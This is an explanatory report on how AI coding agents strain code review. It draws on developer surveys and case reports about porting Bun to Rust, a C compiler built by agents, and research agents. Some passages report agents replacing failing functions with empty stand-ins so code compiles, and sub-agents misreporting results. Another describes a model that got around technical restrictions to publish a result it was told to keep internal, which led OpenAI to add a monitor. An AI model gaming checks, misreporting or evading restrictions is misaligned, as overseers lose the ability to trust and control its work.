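The size of each pull request also affects the queue. Suppose a review takes 48 minutes, of which 12 are fixed and the other 36 grow with the size of the change. Reviewers with a combined eight hours a day can do ten such reviews. Assume also that mistakes are spread evenly through the work, and that reviewers find every one and reread the whole change after it is corrected.

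| Size of each pull request | Minutes per review | Sent back | Most work merged per day, in original-size changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 30 | 5% | 7.6 |
| Original | 48 | 10% | 9.0 |
| Double | 84 | 19% | 9.3 |
| Four times | 156 | 34% | 8.1 |

If developers produce the equivalent of eight original-size changes a day, halving the size of pull requests creates a backlog, because reviewers must do the fixed part of each review twice as often. Making pull requests four times as large leaves almost no spare capacity, because reviewers keep rereading large changes after small corrections. In practice, reviewers also miss more in large changes, so the limit for large pull requests would be too optimistic.

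### Is release the real constraint?

Many engineers object that neither coding nor review was ever the bottleneck in software development. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* instead lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes. On this view, faster coding only adds to the unfinished work waiting at those stages. The article cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a service that runs automated builds and tests. Activity rose sharply on feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, but was flat or falling on the main branch.

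The timing of the delays suggests that release procedures aren't the only constraint. Those procedures mostly apply after a change has merged, but Chen and Stratton's extra three and a half days came before the merge, and the CircleCI gap also appears before code leaves the main branch for release. One junior engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed, quoted by Pipeline Mag, worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week.

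Even if review is slow, speeding it up might not deliver more software. If managers decide on four new features a month, the team will finish about four however quickly it reviews the code. Jellyfish suggests other reasons why faster coding might not produce more features, such as companies using AI mainly on low-risk maintenance, or engineers spending the time they save on more tests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the gap between 2.5 times the pull requests and 1.3 times the releases covers review, merging and release together, so it doesn't show whether faster review alone would increase releases.

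The company with the doubling target comes closer to testing whether review limits output, since it automated much of its review and merged more than twice as many pull requests. Human review would probably have limited its merges otherwise. We don't know whether customers received twice as many improvements. The current evidence therefore supports the view that review limits how much code gets merged, but doesn't yet show that it is the main limit on finished software. A company could test this by giving some randomly chosen teams more time for review, keeping release rules the same, and counting the features that reach users.

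The main constraint can also move from writing code to checking it. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code, writing tests and restructuring code rarely slow her team any more, according to O'Reilly. Verification, review and security now slow the team instead, and the systems that build and test the code are also under strain.

### Which of agents' pull requests people accept

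Bloomberg's agent Pomona keeps each review short by making one small code-quality improvement at a time. Engineers accepted 32 of its 39 pull requests (82%), though with so small a sample the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 91%. Of the 32 accepted, 28 needed no further commits. The team later limited Pomona's changes to 100 lines.

These results show that small automated changes can pass review with little extra work, but not that their size was the reason. Pomona had no comparison group of larger changes, and tidying code is easier to judge than adding a feature. An engineer may also approve a small cleanup because it looks harmless, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure correctness.

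Elsewhere, agents' work fares much worse. Larridin, a software vendor, cites figures from the analytics company LinearB that put the share of AI-generated pull requests merged within 30 days at 32.7%, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. Hyrax reports that LinearB also found agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to begin, compared with 201 for unassisted work. Yet at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month.

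The difference may arise because developers at that company were using agents for their own work and could discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request. When an agent opens pull requests directly, the reviewer has to reject the bad ones. An acceptance rate therefore depends on whether someone discards bad attempts before review, as well as on how good the agent is.

Few authors seem to abandon agents' pull requests outright after receiving comments. Of 2,364 pull requests that had received human feedback, 3.8% were rejected and had no new commit for more than two weeks after the feedback. This strict definition excludes authors who make one token correction and then stop working on the pull request.

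The evidence is mixed on whether agents make changes larger. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* says that smaller, more frequent commits are becoming the norm, but Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger than commits people make alone. Pull requests stayed the same size in Chen and Stratton's data and nearly doubled in size at the company with the doubling target. Some of these findings could be true together, because one pull request can contain many commits.

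Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined contributions to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to an AI model's estimates. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

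### How often people step in

Acceptance figures also leave out the help an agent received while working. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Even when a researcher assigned a task of that length all at once, the work often fell between one-shot and incremental delegation.

The figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't measure how much the interventions helped. People may have stepped in mainly on harder tasks, which could have a lower success rate even if every intervention was useful. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line answer to an hour of repair. For planning someone's day, the length and timing of interruptions matter as much as their number, since questions every half hour would break up a day that a single question ten minutes into a six-hour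 task would leave mostly free.

Approvals are easier to count but are weaker evidence of supervision. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, and about half of the pull requests at the company with the doubling target received a human approval without a comment. Some of those approvals followed careful reading and others probably didn't, but the records look the same.

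## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered a question about how thoroughly they reviewed code, 35% said they did so less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time.

The survey drew 2,590 responses in July and August 2026 from a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review load. Only 9% of the people they emailed responded to the survey. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to respond, or too busy to do so.

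### What reviewers find harder

Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their reviews then and now.

| What happened in reviews | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---:|---:|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
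| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't show how much larger or worse the changes have become. They also depend on respondents' memories of reviewing before AI. The answers about subtly wrong code are an especially poor guide to error rates because reviewers can report only the faults they noticed, so the figure could fall if they started missing more.

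Pull request descriptions have improved, but the developers who submit them have become less able to explain their changes. An agent can write a fluent description of code that its user has barely read. One interviewee used to read changes less closely when the developer had a good record, but now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's.

Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Tools now catch many small faults, but reviewers also have less time for details. 44% said authors discuss design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. A reviewer may therefore not see a questionable design until an agent has built the whole feature.

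Among respondents, 56% found reviewing more draining than before, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. Forty-three percent agreed that it had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code base, and 38% disagreed.

Interviewees were more negative than survey respondents in some respects. They complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that authors didn't properly address their review comments. In the survey, more people said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers with heavy review loads may run into such problems more often.

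### Reviewers who use AI report slightly more difficulty

Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The researchers tested four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

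This doesn't show that AI makes reviewing harder, because overloaded reviewers may turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. In the invented example below, AI lowers every reviewer's chance of struggling by ten percentage points, but busy reviewers are more likely to use it.

| | Struggling among AI users | Struggling among non-users |
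|---|---:|---:|
| 100 reviewers with a heavy load | 63 of 90 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 100 reviewers with a light load | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All 200 reviewers | 68 of 140 (49%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

Overall, AI users struggle more often than non-users, with a correlation of about 0.17, close to the one in the survey. The survey result could therefore arise whether AI helps every reviewer, makes no difference, or adds work because somebody has to check its comments.

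Among respondents, 68% said AI review had made their reviews faster, 11% said it had made them slower, and 78% thought it had improved quality. Even if reviews are faster, the workload could still be worse if there are enough extra pull requests. But METR's first trial showed that developers are poor judges of their own speed, so the 68% figure is better evidence that reviewers like the tools than that the tools save time.

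The ratings of quality have a similar weakness, because respondents could count only the omissions they knew about. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. That worry was the only one of the most severe problems with AI review for which respondents had no helpful strategies.

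### Sending work back to the author

Many reviewers cope by reading selectively, and 57% said they prioritise certain things within a pull request. When asked to choose the two most helpful changes to how their teams work, 27% chose having authors review their own code before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent.

Only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity, but about six in ten of them ranked it among their top two strategies. Fewer than four in ten ranked a rule that pull requests must be ready before review that highly. This is some support for smaller changes from the people who review them, although Newman and colleagues caution that a strategy can seem helpful without being effective.

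### When reviewers refuse to spend effort

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, many of them recruited through open-source projects. Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

Before starting a detailed review of AI-written work, 67% want the automatic tests to pass, 57% want a clear description or statement of intent, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same criteria whoever or whatever wrote the change. Respondents also chose from a list of reasons for postponing or skipping a review:

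- a vague or generic AI-written description (65%)
- a very large change that isn't clearly divided into parts (51%)
- a change in behaviour without tests (51%)
- unfamiliar code without context or an explanation (46%)

These answers show what puts reviewers off, but not how often they actually turn work away.

For many kinds of change, passing the tests is not enough. The researchers asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests.

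| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour the same | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop is for restructuring, where the author claims that nothing has changed for the user and the tests may cover only part of that claim. These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about *human* explanation.

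Respondents objected more to doing the pull request author's work than to AI. One said it was unfair and unsustainable for a change to save the author ten minutes but take an hour of the reviewer's time. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work reviewability debt. It arises when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. If the charity's developer submitted the import feature and couldn't explain why the parser reads the month first, the reviewer would have to find out.

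Authors can reduce this debt by providing evidence that suits the change. Respondents suggested a trial run and a rollback plan for database changes, and screenshots for changes to a page. Some also wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open. If they suspected that a newcomer had little commitment to the project and had submitted AI-written code, 56% would ask the newcomer to demonstrate an understanding of the code before they reviewed it. Only 13% would close such a pull request because the AI output looked unmodified.

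A developer who delegates a whole task can have the agent split the finished work into several pull requests, so that the reviewer doesn't get one huge change. This makes the work easier to read, but nobody checks it until the agent has finished.

### What developers hand over whole

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked developers who should do each of 19 activities. The table shows the answers of the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly.

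| Activity | Mainly the human | About equally | Mainly the agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Mechanical restructuring and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Implementing a change and running tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
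| Deciding that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The order of the activities was similar among the 69 respondents who didn't regularly use agents, though they assigned more of nearly every activity to people.

Splitting work into reviewable chunks is the activity that most directly determines how large each delegated task is. Researchers analysed 2025 writings and one recorded session from four prominent early adopters, who kept this activity for themselves. By 2026, more users thought agents should mainly do the splitting than thought people should. An agent that splits the work also decides which parts a person reviews together, so if it has misunderstood how two parts depend on each other, it may separate them.

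Ververs and colleagues also described two ways of working with an agent. The developer either hands over a clearly defined piece of work and judges the result, or solves the task together with the agent, which takes continuous attention. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working together on a familiar task with an easily checked result, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar or subtle task.

Developers gave similar reasons in their written answers. They hand over a whole task when they know what they want and can easily tell whether they got it. They also do it to save time, work on something else meanwhile, or avoid dull work. For unfamiliar work, one respondent preferred that the agent work without constant supervision but stop at checkpoints to present its evidence, assumptions and a few important decisions.

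Stack Overflow's much larger 2026 survey also found that trust depends on being able to check the work. Almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Among the 17,464 people who answered the question about usage, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% use no AI tools. The survey's 30,903 valid responses came from volunteers rather than a random sample. Its usage figures are also hard to compare with those from earlier years because Stack Overflow changed the wording of the question in 2026, according to Our World in Data.

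People who use AI more tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the company's 2025 data, compared with 30% of weekly users. Ververs and colleagues found the same pattern. Good experiences may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more, so the pattern doesn't show that experienced users can safely delegate larger tasks.

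### Why some insist on approving each suggestion

Ververs and colleagues also analysed 154 written answers about how developers would like to work with an agent. They sorted the answers with help from an AI model and treated them as examples of views, not as a measure of how common each view is.

One reason developers stay closely involved is to keep authority over the work. One respondent uses the agent as an assistant and adviser on complex tasks but always has the final say. Almost all respondents agreed that developers are accountable for an agent's mistakes. But accountability doesn't by itself require a developer to approve every edit, since they can also refuse to ship the finished work.

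Other respondents want to understand the code. One wants to know the whole code base and so prefers an agent whose suggestions they can accept or reject, ideally in small steps. Another lets the agent build a prototype first and then asks it questions until the implementation makes sense. Developers who work this second way can delegate a larger piece and still learn how it works, but they check it later.

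Surveys are useful here because a repository doesn't record what its developers understand. They are less useful for showing which habits preserve that understanding, and the trial by Balepur and colleagues didn't settle that question either.

Some developers worry about losing their skills. The respondent who wanted suggestions in small steps also feared becoming dependent on AI. Another wanted to do some work without an agent, and without being criticized for being slower, because they saw this as the only way to stay able to evaluate an agent's output. Among agent users, 58% were concerned about becoming too reliant on AI tools, and heavier users were no less concerned than lighter ones. Approving suggestions may not address this worry, since reading code is different practice from writing it.

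Close supervision can also become a formality. A respondent who regards software as a craft wrote that reviewing an agent's code quickly becomes boring, and that they end up approving it because the machine says it works. Another, who had been coding for almost 30 years, said they never wanted to write a line of code again.

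## Case reports of large delegated tasks

In 2026, several engineers and researchers published detailed accounts of giving agents jobs that would take people weeks or months. Each covers only one or two projects, so it can show that agents are able to do such a job but not how often they succeed. People are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days in May. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner, Bun's founder, wrote it in Zig, in which the programmer has to arrange for memory to be freed. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many of these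 mistakes when the code is compiled, or turned into a program a computer can run. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port.

Bun's existing test suite was the standard of correctness. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests make almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The old code was a second reference. Sumner wanted a close translation that kept its structure, so an agent could compare each new file with its original.

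Sumner divided the work into about 50 workflows, each of which repeated the same procedure for one small job after another. Typically, one agent did the job, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the author's reasoning. The work went through four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and agents listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
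2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one component at a time.
4. Agents got Bun's commands to run, then fixed failing tests until the suite passed on six platforms.

About 64 agents worked at once at the peak, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began disrupting one another's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the port, he read much of the code and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

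The full suite passed on all six platforms on 14 May. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but says the team would never have spent that year on a rewrite.

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the outcome. The Rust version ran only in debug builds, which developers use for testing, so release builds never added the file and automatic page updates failed in some projects. An agent caused another regression by setting a storage size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that the real value would come later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some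 real projects. The AI reviewers and the test suite had missed both faults.

### What others confirmed about Bun

Willison (2026), a software developer, found the version number "Bun v1.4.0" and the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. The latest public release of Bun was still 1.3.14, so Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to its own users. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran the same script on the old version and the Rust version. The old version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes in a run of 4,096. Database connections had also consistently frozen when a paused server resumed, but they recovered with the Rust version.

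Other outside accounts are more critical. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays complaints that the team had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version didn't have. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but it could still have edited some. Some edits would have been reasonable. For example, one test failed because it expected Bun to give up on a very deeply nested file, which the Rust version could read because it used less memory.

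The port also took much longer to reach most users than to pass its tests. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists missed release dates, starting with 7 July, and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. The stable version came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge, according to Bun's release announcement (2026). It also contained many new features, so the port can't account for all of that time. According to the same announcement, Bun now passes 1,517 more tests written for Node.js, an older program it aims to replace. Those tests are a useful outside reference, though the gain includes work done after the port.

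### Building a C compiler from scratch

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes asking 16 agents to write from scratch a C compiler that could build Linux. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000, an average of about 50 lines of finished code and $10 per session.

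Each agent reserved a small task, such as handling "if" statements, by writing a file to a shared folder. It did the work, merged it with the others' changes and released the task, after which a new session began. No agent coordinated the rest. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback, and didn't supervise individual steps. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic testing of new commits.

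The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Earlier, each agent could work on a different failing test, but compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the script could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

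The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, the programs it produces with every optimisation switched on run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimisation off. It also relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the agents' version of that part took more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations, without complete success. The agents had clear targets for efficiency and size but missed both, so comparing work with a reference can reveal a fault that the agent isn't able to repair.

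Anthropic released the code, and compiler specialists tested it. In results posted on GitHub, the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 randomly generated programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes both tools, followed up by reducing each failure he found to a few lines of code and asking Codex to repair it. After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool found no further errors. For programs of that kind, the error rate is now probably below about one in 67,000.

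Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, is less optimistic in *The Claude C Compiler* about how well the compiler would handle unfamiliar programs. He judges that several design choices served to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. Regehr's repairs suggest that the design was at least sound enough to improve, since 11 small changes wouldn't have fixed a compiler that worked only on its own tests.

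But Regehr's tools generate only valid programs, so they can't test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that it often accepts them, including programs that do arithmetic on values that can't be added or declare the same name repeatedly. The blog's writer, who has built commercial compilers, suggests that the model learned mostly from code that already compiles and therefore contains few such errors. The writer also found that the code for one optimisation had no effect on the test programs. Regehr concludes that the compiler isn't even a useful prototype by the standards of production compilers.

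### Research questions with no answer to compare with

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed from the data a model was given earlier.

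Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which could launch sub-agents. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. People intervened three times: to repair a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable final draft. The automatic checks were AI reviews of the drafts by a sub-agent and outside reviewing tools.

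The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The research was much weaker. The original authors graded the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents had begun with ideas similar to the authors' own but abandoned them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper claiming that the detector it had been looking for couldn't exist. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

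Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent such early decisions. An agent couldn't start writing for 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that it had explored enough. Exploration in the personas run ended after five hours, so the sub-agent's check evidently didn't hold the agent back. The later AI reviews worked better, naming many of the faults the human authors would criticise. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers were poor and it might have rejected good ones too.

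The human grades also have weaknesses. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The paper discloses that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found many of the same problems. That agent did use real data, but it used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the most promising one properly.

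### How a reference keeps mistakes from spreading

An agent translating Bun's 900th file works from the Zig version of that file, so a mistake in the 12th file is unlikely to mislead it. If the two files don't work together, a failing test shows the result the old program would have given. Agents can repair many such mistakes separately. The earlier formula for a chain of dependent steps, (1 − ε)^*n*, therefore underestimates the chance of success for most of a port. Compiling part of Linux with GCC had a similar effect, because it combined the files under test with files known to work.

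When a research agent rejects a hypothesis too early, its later experiments test something else, without causing any error that would expose the mistake. Every calculation in the final paper can be correct even though the agent gave up on the best idea on the first day. A specialist who saw the small dataset after five hours might have asked for a larger one, which would have taken a few minutes. Nobody tested whether a few such checks would have rescued the papers.

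The missing reference probably isn't the only reason the research failed and the port succeeded. The port also had a newer model, 55 times the model budget of one research run, and an engineer who watched for most of the project. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers is a closer comparison. In that experiment, an agent using the same harness and an older model built and released an iPhone app on its own. The app had no older version to match, but it's much easier to tell whether an app works than whether a research idea is worth another day of work.

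A reference version exposes errors only in the behaviour that somebody compares with it. In another of Bun's regressions, the Rust version crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, which the Zig version could read. Running both versions on the same random files, as compiler researchers do with two compilers, might have exposed the problem. The reference can also contain bugs. The agents copied at least one from the Zig code, and it began to cause crashes only when the incorrect storage size made Bun run that code.

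### A good result from unacceptable conduct

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which checking the result would have missed the problem. An internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement, which other participants then used. The model had been instructed to report the result only inside the company, but it followed the contest's rules, which were to post results publicly, and got around technical restrictions to do so.

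In another incident, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved, so checking each action separately could also miss the problem. OpenAI found these incidents because it had limited the model to monitored internal use. It paused access, then added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence seems likely to exceed a limit the user has set, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

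OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, acknowledging rules early on but ignoring them days later. Both papers the agents wrote exceeded the page limit.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The company doesn't give detection rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations. The first version of the system also interrupted users more than necessary. OpenAI restored limited access after these tests, but it doesn't mention any outside evaluation of the monitor.

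### How much work the agents did between checks

The assignments were very large, but the delegation size depended on who or what was checking.

| Verifier | Bun port | C compiler | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | One file or a small group of fixes | No fixed interval | Usually a whole draft |
| Compiler and tests | The whole translation at first, then one component or group of tests | Usually one small task | No test of the conclusions |
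| People | Irregular checks on most days | Irregular checks, mainly of the tests and recurring faults | A draft near the deadline, then the finished paper |

Building the C compiler was mostly a long series of small, automatically checked tasks. Shape of Code applies the chain formula to it, assuming that each of the compiler's 351 files has a 90% chance of being right. A single attempt would almost never get every file right, but 13 attempts at an 11-file part would give a 99% chance of at least one correct version, provided the tests can identify it.

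The Bun port partly breaks this pattern. Sumner had told the agents not to run the compiler while they translated, because it was too slow with so many working at once. They wrote the whole program with only AI reviewers checking it, and none of it worked at first. The agents then fixed the 16,000 compiler errors, about 11 per file, through thousands of small repairs. This was practical because the compiler gives the file and line of each error, and the agents could work on different components at once.

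The research agents also worked in small steps and ran many automatic checks. Sub-agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every instance. Running these checks more often would have caught more wrong numbers, but the checks couldn't show whether a hypothesis deserved more work.

None of the accounts has a comparison group. Nobody repeated the Bun port with fewer reviewers, or with the compiler checking each file as an agent finished it, so it isn't clear which parts of the procedure were necessary. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year is also based on judgement rather than measurement.

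Sumner, Carlini and OpenAI all had reasons to present their projects favourably. Sumner and Carlini work for the company whose models they used, and OpenAI was describing its own safeguards. Sumner had set aside a week to see whether the port was possible and didn't expect it to work. If it had failed, he might not have written about it. Carlini does report failures, including that earlier Claude models could barely produce a working compiler.

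Both engineers also knew a lot about how to check the work. Sumner had written the original Bun and could compare the Zig and Rust code himself. A developer who delegated work on an unfamiliar code base of the same size would have the same tests but would be less likely to notice what the tests missed.
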